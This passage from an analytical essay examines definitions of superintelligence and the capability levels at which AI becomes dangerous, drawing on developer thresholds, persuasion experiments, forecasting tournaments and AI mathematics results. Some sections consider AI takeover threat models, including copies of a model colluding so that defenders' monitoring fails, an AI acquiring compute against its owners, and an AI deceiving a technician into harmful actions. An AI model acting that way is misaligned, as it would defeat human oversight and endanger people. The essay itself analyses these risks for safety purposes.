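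All of this assumes that people get the better tools in time, but Narayanan and Kapoor give some evidence that they may not. In areas where mistakes have serious consequences, they find that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. There are good reasons for the delay. For example, a commercial tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Still, a hospital or power company that takes twenty years to adopt new AI will not have defences that improve as fast as the AI attacking it.

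Slow adoption does offer some protection. An organisation that distrusts AI won't connect it to anything important, which limits the AI's power as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. This helps much less against an AI that can break into systems than against one that has to wait for people to give it access.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that AI is too unlike earlier technologies for their view of it as one more tool to be right. The writer thinks that their policy conclusions may still be correct, but mainly because AI is not normal, which makes it especially important that the West does not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones. This argument treats danger as relative too, since safety depends on the defenders keeping up.

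The defenders' AI must also be on their side. Suppose people's best tool for detecting a hostile AI is another copy of the same AI. If the copies cooperate, the tool adds nothing to *h*, and the defenders are left with older or weaker systems that they can trust. People acting with the help of AI would then be a much weaker opponent than that description suggests.

The essay's largest gap is military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out because it involves classified capabilities and needs its own analysis. That limit is reasonable for an essay about technology in society, but an argument about extinction has to cover military contests, because in them governments would be under the most pressure to give AI real power.

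### The case for a fixed level

Some harms require a certain level of skill, and the attacker's first step is no harder when the defenders know much more. For example, anyone who can strike a match can burn down a dry forest, even if a forester knows far more about fire. The forester's knowledge will help to put the fire out once it has started.

Biological weapons are the usual example. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, the institutions that prevent biological attacks have historically assumed that the necessary expertise is rare and slow to acquire. If so, people are safe partly because few of those who might want such a weapon can make one. An AI that gave the expertise to anyone who asked would weaken this protection even if defenders remained as capable as before. The essay cites trials that Anthropic published in May 2025, in which its Claude Opus 4 model improved people's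 performance on relevant tasks by a factor of 2.53. That figure compares people who had the model with people who didn't, and doesn't take into account those who would have to respond to an attack.

If the main danger is a task such as making a weapon capable of mass killing, an AI would not have to be smarter than humanity to be dangerous. Human specialists have already made such weapons, so the required ability cannot be far above that of the best people, and for known weapons it must be within the human range. An AI could reach it while remaining worse than people at most other things. In that case, a government that waited for superintelligence before taking precautions would wait too long.

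One reply is that the level of ability at which AI becomes dangerous is higher than it looks. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that assessments of AI often put too much weight on explicit knowledge, which can be written down, and too little on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. It adds that they neglect how hard it is to join the stages of a weapons programme together and build an organisation that lasts. If so, a model that answers every technical question correctly may still leave its user far from able to produce a weapon.

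This is a good reason to doubt that access to a chatbot is enough, but danger could still depend on a fixed level of ability, provided that level is high. The argument gives more support to the relative view in the case of organisations. If a project needs a large team for several years, the authorities have several years to find it, so its success depends partly on whether it can evade them. The article therefore recommends that governments concentrate on disrupting projects' efforts to acquire expertise and integrate the stages.

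Causing human extinction is also much harder than carrying out a terrible attack. Survivors would isolate themselves, look for treatments and try to find out who was responsible, so the attacker would then face opponents. Sienicki and Sienicki reject the claim that AI must be superintelligent to be highly consequential, since a specialised system in an important position can do great damage. But they say that anyone who argues that a moderately capable system could cause extinction makes a much stronger claim, and needs a credible account of why nobody could recover. The case for a fixed level is therefore strong for single catastrophes, but it works for extinction only if the harm would be so complete or so sudden that human skill no longer mattered.

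An AI acting for its own purposes would also need to be able to do without people. If it killed everyone while it still depended on them for electricity and spare parts, it would soon stop running. A reader who responded to Raemon's post on "overwhelming superintelligence" suggests treating this ability as the point at which an AI's goals begin to matter. The reader calls an AI "independence gaining" if it could obtain energy and build copies of its own hardware with no further human help.

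How intelligent an AI would have to be depends on the equipment it starts with. An AI connected to the present-day internet might earn money and order parts by post. With only the technology of the 1800s, it might have to mine coal and build a steam engine to drive a mechanical computer. An AI that already controlled a factory could be less intelligent than either. This threshold is absolute in that it is defined by a task rather than by comparison with people, but its value varies with the starting equipment. It also covers only part of what a takeover would require, since people might resist.

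### Whether "overwhelming" describes the AI or the world

Raemon's term "overwhelmingly superintelligent" has the same ambiguity. He means an AI overwhelmingly more capable than humanity as a whole. One critic replied under his post that an AI need not be qualitatively smarter than humanity to overwhelm it. Whether people are overwhelmed also depends on how good their countermeasures are. On this view, "overwhelming" describes a relation between the AI and the world, although Raemon's term sounds as if it describes the AI's mind.

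Raemon first answered that this was an advantage of the term. He argued that people want to avoid an AI that is both overwhelming and unfriendly, and that they can do so either by not building AI of a given power or by making civilisation more robust. The critic thought that anyone trying to reduce the risk had to distinguish these two approaches. In the critic's view, controlling an AI probably becomes basically hopeless at some level of ability, which the critic calls "galaxy-brained superintelligence" while conceding that the name is silly. Below that level, an AI may still pose a substantial risk of takeover, but better defences could prevent one. Raemon then partly withdrew his answer, explaining that he had been thinking of an AI so intelligent that humanity would need a similarly large change to deal with it, perhaps by enhancing human intelligence or by using very capable AI to guard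 the whole planet.

In the toy model, the level the critic has in mind is a rating far above any the defenders could reach. If people could never get beyond a rating of 3,000, even with every tool they could build and trust, an AI at 4,200 would win 99.9% of contests against them at their best. Its danger would still come from an advantage over people, but the threshold would be fixed for practical purposes, because nothing people did could raise it. The two views of danger therefore agree about AIs that strong, but they differ about every AI below that level, including all the ones people will have to deal with first.

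Another reader proposed the term "takeover-capable AI", which refers directly to what people are worried about and doesn't imply that the AI must have a different category of intelligence. The reader points out that individual people have repeatedly taken over much of the known world, though they were smarter than those around them only in limited ways. They did so partly through ordinary social dominance, persuading one group after another that it would be better off obeying.

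The term "takeover-capable" is useful because it covers both contests and fixed tasks. It also makes clear that the danger depends on circumstances, since an AI could be takeover-capable in a careless world but not in a careful one. But testing the AI alone can't establish whether the term applies, so the term doesn't help anyone find the danger threshold it refers to.

Neither name specifies how much of humanity the AI would face. If people used only a fraction of their combined power against it, an AI could win while being far less capable than humanity as a whole. Governments might disagree about whether there was a threat, or hope that somebody else would deal with it. One participant in the discussion therefore suggests comparing all the machine intelligence that can coordinate with the part of human intelligence that people can coordinate. This seems closer to the real contest than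 a comparison between a single AI and eight billion people. It could favor either side, since AIs with different owners and goals may also fail to cooperate.

Raemon had said that he was worried about overwhelming AI and, in brackets, about AI that might quickly become overwhelming. The critic thought the bracketed addition obscured a large difference between an AI that is already uncontrollable and an AI that could build an uncontrollable one. An AI somewhat more capable than people could very probably build a far more powerful successor within months or years if it had the resources, but might not be able to with very few. People may still be able to deny it those resources, but doing so would be too late once the successor exists.

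Raemon agreed that the distinction was real and found the potential builder somewhat less worrying, though he would rather nobody built either. Designing the successor requires a fixed level of ability, but getting enough computing power against its owners' wishes requires an advantage over them. A potential builder may therefore be able to design the successor well before it could win a fight with humanity, and during that time the outcome depends a good deal on who controls the computers.

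### Danger levels in developers' policies

AI companies have had to decide what level of ability is dangerous without an agreed definition of "superintelligence." They set separate thresholds for particular abilities and attach safeguards to each. These thresholds concern severe or catastrophic harm, and none is specifically for extinction.

OpenAI has two main levels, High and Critical. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity:

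- It can find and develop working "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws unknown to the makers of the software, at all levels of severity in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

In September 2026 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. The company is concerned that people might misuse such a model and that the model might take harmful actions without authorisation.

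The Critical threshold is best described as mixed, because it is absolute in form but becomes harder to meet as defences improve. It specifies tasks that the model must complete and does not require it to be better than any person. But the terms "hardened" and "zero-day" depend on the defenders, since a target is hardened by the standards of those who protect it, and a flaw stops being a zero-day once they have found it. The definition gives no date for these standards, unlike the threshold that Genewein and colleagues tie to the technology of 2010. If the owners of every critical system used Astra to find and repair all the flaws it could detect, Astra might no longer be able to break into a hardened system, and it would then fall below the threshold without having changed.

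Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons work differently. The lower one, CB-1, concerns known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

CB-1 also mixes absolute and relative thresholds. It specifies a task, but "help" compares a person who has the model with the same person without it. The definition includes the model's users but not the skill of those who would respond to an attack. If other sources offered more assistance, a new model would add less and might not count as a significant help, even though its user could do the same damage. An earlier study, IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, noted that Anthropic sometimes defined risk in relative terms.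 One tentative standard required the risk of misuse with AI to be roughly equal to the risk without it.

The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. Anthropic revised it in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reproduces the new wording, under which a model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons. The model must enable a well-resourced team to complete the whole project without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

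CB-2 is also mixed. It measures ability relative to people, but it treats something close to a fixed level of ability as dangerous. The specialist indicates how hard the project is. The model has to be good enough to replace her on it, but need not surpass her or outwit anyone who might try to stop the team. However, the words "scarce" and "currently" tie the definition to present conditions. If universities trained thousands of such specialists, replacing one would no longer meet the definition, even though the model would be just as useful to the team and the world would be more dangerous.

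The comparison group for novel weapons has changed. In March 2025, Anthropic added a higher threshold for weapons development, which covered models that could substantially improve the capabilities of moderately resourced state programmes. The test is now whether a model can replace one exceptional person. Anthropic describes the 2026 change as a clarification and thinks its earlier reasons for placing models below the threshold still apply. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' published terms, notes that outside reviewers or regulators might judge this differently.

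A threshold of this kind is hard to test without people. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and has also placed the later Opus 5.5 below its higher threshold for these weapons. It made the same decision about Mythos 5, but called it "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, according to a copy of its report titled *Claude Fable 5*. An outside *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the company's decision on that later model depended heavily on evaluations that need a great deal of human work. A computer can check whether a program has broken into another program, but to find out whether a model can replace a leading specialist, someone with similar knowledge has to examine its output.

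Anthropic has a further threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is relevant to the difference between an overwhelming AI and one that could build it. One part is met if AI doubles the rate of progress, so that two years of advances at the 2018–2024 pace take only one. Anthropic has clarified that this means progress in AI capabilities, not its researchers' productivity. This standard is fixed because it refers to a past period. Anthropic also considers whether a model could substitute for its own research scientists and engineers, and judged that Opus 5 was not close to doing so. If those researchers use AI themselves, this second standard rises whenever their tools improve, and a model could get no closer to meeting it even as research overall accelerated.

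## How far above human ability machines can go

An AI that is better than every human may be only slightly better, because some tasks leave little room to improve on the best people. Suppose that, under the chess rating formula used above, perfect play in some contest would earn a rating of 3,200 and the best people are rated 3,000. An AI that played perfectly would be superhuman but would win only about 76% of its games against them. If perfect play would earn 4,200 instead, the AI would almost never lose to them.

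The same question arises for the abilities that decide real conflicts, such as predicting what other people will do and persuading them. If people are already close to the limit of what is possible in these, an AI could pass every threshold set by comparison with individuals and gain little extra power. If the limit is far above them, an AI that passes those thresholds may go on to gain a much larger advantage.

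### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, thinks people are already fairly near the upper limit of intelligence. In posts from March 2026, which the economics blog Noahpinion quotes, he objects to the idea that intelligence is like height and could grow without limit. He calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares raising it to "making the ball rounder", which makes little difference once the ball is close to a perfect sphere.

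Towell's critical reply, *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, explains that the ratio measures how efficiently a system turns experience into knowledge it can use in new situations. If a clever person needs 100 examples to master a new kind of problem and a perfect learner would need 80, no machine could need fewer than 80, however much computing power it had. A machine could therefore be at most 1.25 times as efficient as that person.

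Chollet grants that clever individuals are not quite at the bound. He also grants that machines will have advantages besides intelligence in his sense, including faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of these through external tools.

Such a bound exists in theory. AIXI, the incomputable agent at the top of the Legg–Hutter scale, learns from data as efficiently as anything can on average, and Genewein and colleagues count this among the limits on any ASI. But nobody has measured how close people are to that limit. Chollet's claim that they are already near it is a conjecture that the mathematics neither supports nor contradicts.

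The conjecture would also be less reassuring than it sounds, because what a system can do depends on how much experience it learns from as well as on the ratio. If a machine gets through a million examples while the clever person gets through a hundred, the factor of 1.25 hardly matters. Chollet doesn't deny this, since he doesn't count speed and memory as part of intelligence. His view is reassuring about extinction only if he is also right that tools can give people the same advantages.

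Towell thinks this is the weakest part of the case. A notebook can store any amount of writing, but it doesn't increase the number of things a person can hold in mind and relate at once, which Towell puts at about seven. Someone who has written down 500 variables still has to think about them a few at a time, and will miss any pattern that appears only when all 500 are considered together. Towell's example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts of a molecule affect one another simultaneously. Biologists with supercomputers worked on the problem for decades before AlphaFold succeeded.

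People can partly get around this limit by grouping things, as a chess master sees a familiar formation of pieces as one item. Chollet could also point out that AlphaFold is itself a tool that biologists now use, but a biologist who asks it for a structure is handing the problem to a machine, not widening her own working memory. If the tools that let people keep up include AI as capable as the AI they face, Chollet's argument becomes the same as Narayanan and Kapoor's about people acting with the help of AI, and it also depends on that AI being on their side.

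### Irreducible error

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason to expect that AI will outperform people by as much as it does in chess at only a few tasks. Many events are partly random, so even perfect judgement would leave some "irreducible error", and they think people are already close to that minimum in many areas.

Chance can limit how far one forecaster outscores another. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose a certain kind of candidate wins 70% of elections. A perfect forecaster says 70% every time, and her average score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Someone who says 60% every time averages 0.22. The perfect forecaster knows exactly how likely each result is, but she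 leads by only 0.01 because nearly all of both scores comes from chance.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and stress that this is much narrower than a prediction about persuasion in general. They object that earlier tests of AI persuasion only asked people whether they believed a claim, or tried to get them to give a £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity of their own accord.

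They admit that the predictions are not quite precise. It is unclear how much allowance to make for what they call minor human limitations, such as poor calibration in forecasting (saying 90% about things that happen 70% of the time) or limited patience in persuasion. The size of this allowance matters because patience is one of the most obvious ways in which a machine differs from a person. If an advantage that comes from patience doesn't count, it is hard to see what result would prove the predictions wrong.

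How much error is irreducible also depends on what a forecaster knows. Suppose someone who reads the local newspapers can divide those same elections into two equal groups, one in which the candidate wins 95% of the time and one in which he wins 45%. The overall figure is still 70%, but the best possible average score falls from 0.21 to about 0.15, because some of the error that looked like chance came from ignorance. A forecaster that can read everything may therefore be able to beat the best people by more than their scores suggest, although some error from chance will remain.

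### What digital systems can do that brains cannot

The argument that machines could far exceed human ability rests mainly on abilities that Chollet would not call intelligence. Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital systems that grow with more computing power. An AI can take in several books in seconds. It can think faster, either by speeding up each step or by doing many at once, and its working memory can be far larger than a person's. It can also move from one computer to another.

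Copying probably has the greatest consequences. A hospital that wants a second surgeon as good as its first has to wait years for someone to train. The owner of an AI can copy everything it has learned along with its code, run the copies only when they are needed, and restore any of them from a backup. Developers can also combine what copies of the same model learn by pooling the numerical adjustments computed for each copy, whereas people have to put their experience into words that others may misunderstand.

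AI systems could become far more numerous and less expensive to run without becoming more intelligent. If the trends of the past decade lasted another ten years, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold. In principle, that would be enough to run ten billion copies of an AI for every copy that can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. Genewein and colleagues also give a more cautious estimate, in which investment stops growing and the cost of computing falls to a quarter of its previous level each year. A job that costs $1 billion in computing today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

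Digital systems may also be worse than people at forming deep abstractions. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by N. Lawrence that people form them because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that bottleneck may never have to form such abstractions, and so may not learn how. Towell also thinks the bottleneck produces human abstraction, but adds that it hides from people whatever is too complicated to fit through. Both could be right, in which case machines would find patterns too complicated for people to notice but miss some human simplifications.

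Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if one considers groups of AIs. They also write that an ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they list limits that would apply to it:

- Physics limits how fast signals travel and how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do.
- Experiments on things that nobody can simulate accurately, such as organisms, economies and societies, have to run in real time.
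- Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible.
- Measurements are imprecise and knowledge is incomplete, which limits prediction and control.
- Some problems need more computation than any machine could perform, and others have no general method of solution at all.

Only some of these limits are close enough to human ability to matter here. Physics would allow a kilogram of matter to process about 10⁵⁰ bits a second, which would not constrain any machine that anyone is likely to build. The speed of light is a more restrictive limit. A signal takes at least 0.067 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth, and a mind running at a million times human speed would experience that as about eighteen and a half hours. Such a mind could not think as a single mind if it were spread across several continents, though its parts could still exchange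 messages.

Limits on experiments and measurement apply to both people and machines, so they reduce the advantage of thinking better. Suppose the effect of small measurement errors on a forecast doubles every day, as it might in weather. Forecasting one more day ahead with the same accuracy then requires measurements twice as precise, and measurements a thousand times as precise would add only about ten days. An AI that chose its experiments well could need fewer of them, but it would still have to wait for their results.

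The limits on computation are the least certain. Some are theorems, but others rest on unproved conjectures that most computer scientists believe, and many apply only to the hardest cases of a problem. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell from their list of limits whether an ASI could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing. The list rules out an all-powerful machine, but few people who argue for the risk of extinction need to assume one. It leaves open how far a machine could surpass people at any task that would matter in a conflict.

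### Persuasion

Persuasion gives the best measurement so far, because experimenters have compared AI directly with people chosen for their skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the figures below show how much further each group of persuaders moved opinion than those control chats did.

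| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies for the experiment, had about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their average improved a little, but by no more than chance could explain. The highest of 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 points, compared with the AI's average of 13.9.

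The AI's lead depended on the length and speed of its replies, which bears directly on Chollet's claim. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and across all the groups the number of claims correlated strongly with how far opinions moved.

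At equal speed, the best debaters were as good as the AI, roughly as one would expect if people were near a ceiling in the quality of what they say. Chollet's second point, that people can get speed from tools, has less support. Practising with an AI didn't make the debaters type any faster. But they had little chance to use tools, because the experiment disabled pasting and required them to write each message during the conversation. Ordinarily, a campaign worker could paste in prepared answers or let an AI draft them. The experiment therefore compared AI with prepared people who had no AI to write for them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about people acting with the help of AI remains untested.

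The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting each participant give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

oliviahelens describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions on forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. For persuasion this goes too far. Their prediction concerns getting people to act against their own self-interest, and a changed opinion about policy costs nothing. Giving up a few pence to a children's charity is the kind of test they had already called uninformative when the sum was £20. Nobody in these experiments handed over a password or let a stranger into a building.

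However, the restriction to self-interest offers less protection than it seems to. Fraud victims usually believe they are serving their own interests, because the fraudster has deceived them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a persuader's share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. An AI that wanted a technician to do something harmful could therefore try to convince her that it was harmless, without having to persuade her to act against what she saw as her own interests.

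Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which they could not distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The fading matters for elections and for any slow campaign to win people's trust. It matters less if an AI needs one person to make a single decision, such as giving away a password, because the password still works if that person later regrets it.

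The number of conversations an AI can hold may matter more than its lead in each one. At 14 minutes per conversation, all 56 debaters working eight-hour days without a break could hold about 1,900 a day. An AI could hold a million at once if it had enough computers and a million people willing to talk. Even the restricted AI, which was no more persuasive than a coached debater, would then have far more influence than all the debaters together. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that reaching people is difficult, because people have little attention to spare and platforms may tighten their checks on who is writing. They also tested only written conversations between strangers, and think that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the persuaders in their study.

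### Forecasting

AI forecasters have improved quickly. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 did not do significantly better than answering 50% to every question. On an early version of ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding new questions, the best models had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecasts on questions from prediction markets, and 0.136 when they couldn't. The general public scored about 0.121. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.096.

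By late 2025 one specialised system had caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, where *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that their scores were statistically indistinguishable. The system was compared with the median forecast of about eight superforecasters per question, and the report acknowledges that the benchmark is relatively easy. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

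Less than seven months later, AIs came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament that ended on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. People came third and fourth. The newspaper also reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecast as well as superforecasters. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that two AIs took the top places in the tournament.

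Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, is more cautious. It notes that parity means only that the two are statistically indistinguishable, and compares tournament results to exhibition matches. That is fair, because it can take hundreds of questions to distinguish a small lead from chance, so the winner of a single tournament may be the luckiest of several good forecasters. Luck is a poorer explanation for three AIs finishing in the top five, particularly if most of the entrants were human.

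The people in these comparisons probably had help from AI. The same forecaster writes that top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. The Cup was therefore closer to a contest between AI and people using AI than the persuasion experiments were, which makes the result more impressive. It also makes the result harder to interpret, because some of the human entrants' skill came from AI.

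Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting has held so far, though it looks less secure than it did in 2025. AI and people would perform equally well if both had reached the lowest error that chance allows, but they would also do so for a while if AI were overtaking people. The faults that AI forecasters still have favour the second explanation. Telling the Future reports that they misapply probability, are sometimes too confident, and can't read some web pages. If they match the best people despite these faults, then correcting the faults should put them ahead, and the lowest possible error must be at least somewhat below what people now achieve.

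The AIs' strengths also suggest that some of the remaining error comes from ignorance. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's electoral board to answer one question, and followed Vatican newsletters to answer another about the Pope's travels. A superforecaster could in principle do the same reading, but she will not do it for every question, because research that takes an AI half an hour would take her a week.

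How much power a lead in forecasting brings is a separate question. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth, had made 6% since June on $100,000 of bets in a prediction market. One of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in that market's history. The second figure is weak evidence about forecasting in general, because the most successful of many gamblers will always look remarkable. Winnings also have to come from other gamblers. If AI forecasters soon dominate these markets, as another Preseen founder expects, each will be betting mostly against other AIs, and being better than people will earn very little.

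Tournament questions also differ from those that someone in a conflict needs to answer. A typical tournament question is whether some event will happen by September, but a plotter or a general wants to know what the other side will do if he takes a certain step. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier AIs were significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AIs were still behind top superforecasters, and expected gradual improvement. An opponent can also make himself harder to predict by letting Fearon's private coin toss decide when he moves.

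### Mathematics

Proving a theorem is a fixed task, and whether a proof works doesn't depend on chance. If people were close to the limit of what is possible in mathematics, most problems that the whole profession had failed to solve would be impossible or would need hopelessly long proofs, and an AI better than every mathematician would have little left to prove.

Results from 2026 suggest there was plenty left. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. They also mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI generated in a single batch. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof and many of the manuscripts are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check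 every step. Noahpinion reports that an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years.

Each case compares the AI with everyone who had tried the problem. That group seems close to the very high standard Genewein and colleagues set for ASI, a whole field of experts, and those mathematicians had computers and libraries and could consult one another. But these were not experiments, and nobody recorded how many people worked seriously on each problem or for how long. A conjecture can stay open for decades because few people think it is worth several years of work. The list also leaves out problems the AIs tried and failed to solve. It shows that AI has done things mathematicians had not done, but we can't tell from it how large AI's lead is.

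It does not refute Chollet either. An AI might have found these proofs by having better ideas than any mathematician, or by trying a vast number of ordinary ones. Genewein and colleagues say that work on this scale can be done today only with a great deal of computing, which gives some support to the second explanation. For Chollet, the second would mean that the AI was faster than people whose conversion ratio was just as good, though that distinction might matter little to those who had hoped to prove the theorem first.

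Genewein and colleagues' list includes candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logical puzzles grows exponentially with their size. If one of these refutations is correct, part of the supposed limit on what any machine can do is not a real limit.

Most theorems don't give anyone power. The main exception is in cryptography, because many of the ciphers that protect banks and armies rely on mathematical problems that everyone assumes are hard, though nobody has proved it. An AI that found a fast way to solve one of these problems could read secret messages until the senders noticed and changed the cipher.

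## What commentators mean by the word and what they conclude about risk

Results like these persuade some commentators that superintelligence has already arrived, while others look at the same results and think it is still far off. They disagree partly about what the machines can do and partly about what the word means. Readers can test how much an argument about risk depends on the word by substituting someone else's definition of "superintelligence" and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, the writer needs a good reason for having chosen the original definition.

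### Superintelligence as something already here

The economics writer Noah Smith makes the best case for an early arrival of superintelligence, in an essay that Asia Times republished in early 2026. He argues that a hundred years ago most people would have counted quick calculation and a good memory as part of intelligence. Once computers far surpassed people at both, people began to reserve the word for what machines still couldn't do, such as holding a conversation or reasoning about ideas. Smith thinks AI has now roughly matched people at those things too, while keeping a computer's speed and memory. He already counts that combination as superintelligence, even if AI never reasons much better than a clever person.

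One of his examples is an AI that ran an automated laboratory to find cheaper ways to make protein. It tested 6,000 combinations in each round. A human researcher might test 20 or 30 in a good month, and at that rate would need 17 to 25 years to match one round. The AI cut the cost by 40%.

Smith's definition suits the extinction argument in one respect, because anyone in a conflict with an AI would face its speed and memory as well as its reasoning. The fact that computers have had speed and memory for decades is no reason to ignore them. The definition is also less eccentric than it sounds, because Smith's AI would count as a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense if it had no gaps in its abilities.

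Today's AI has gaps, but Smith says that people had them too when they conquered the planet. He bets that today's AI could defeat humanity and take control of the Earth if it had three more things: permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and automation of the whole chain of AI production. He admits that he may be wrong, but doubts that he will still be wrong in three or four years.

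Long-term memory is an odd item on that list, because Smith has just counted memory among AI's superhuman abilities. He presumably means that a language model recalls a great deal from its training but can't keep learning afterwards. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) names both the lack of long-term memory and the inability to learn on the fly as weaknesses of present AI. A person who could learn nothing new after today would be at a serious disadvantage in any long struggle. The AI that wins Smith's bet is therefore more capable than the existing AI he calls superintelligent, and it has not yet been built.

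Smith suggests that people who don't want to hand over the planet should think about restricting autonomy, robots or automated AI production. This goes further than his bet that the three together would be enough for a takeover, because restricting one of them prevents a takeover only if AI couldn't take over without it. An AI without robots might pay people to do its physical work, at least for a while. How well the restrictions would work also depends on how capable the AI is. With Smith's kind of superintelligence, people decide whether to grant the three things, but if the word meant Raemon's overwhelming superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humanity as a whole, the AI might acquire them without permission.

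In a footnote, Smith says he is much more worried that people will use AI for bioterrorism that wipes out humanity before any autonomous AI could. This worry doesn't depend on how superintelligence is defined, because such an attack would require only a model that gives enough help to someone who wants to kill everyone.

Readers who commented on the essay at Noahpinion, Smith's blog, saw the problem with his use of "superintelligence". One wrote that he was confusing the issue, because most people who discuss superintelligence mean a general intelligence more powerful than ours, and today's AI is well below human level at many common-sense tasks. Another called his use of the word "rhetorically fun and strategically risky", since people would argue about the label instead of deciding what to do about autonomy and self-improvement. A third suggested ignoring the label and watching whether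 AI systems gain sustained autonomy, the ability to modify themselves, and economic power that people don't oversee. These criteria are close to Smith's own, so he and the third reader could agree about the danger while disagreeing about whether superintelligence has arrived.

By July 2026 Smith wrote on Noahpinion that AGI or ASI, "or whatever you want to call it, is certainly here", and asked why so little had changed. Most people used AI every day, but they still commuted, sat at computers and collected their pay. Employment had held up, and productivity was growing at a decent but unremarkable rate. Smith cited the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who blames bottlenecks such as governance, and quoted Clifford Sosin, whose more radical explanation is that intelligence achieves less than people expected.

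Sosin writes that "superintelligence arrived" and that most people failed to notice because it was "kind of incremental". His test is to talk to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, for an hour, then to your ten smartest friends, and ask who is smarter. The test compares the model with ten individuals, and only in conversation, which favours a model trained on text about almost everything. An AI could easily seem smarter than the friends and still be unable to run a shop for a year.

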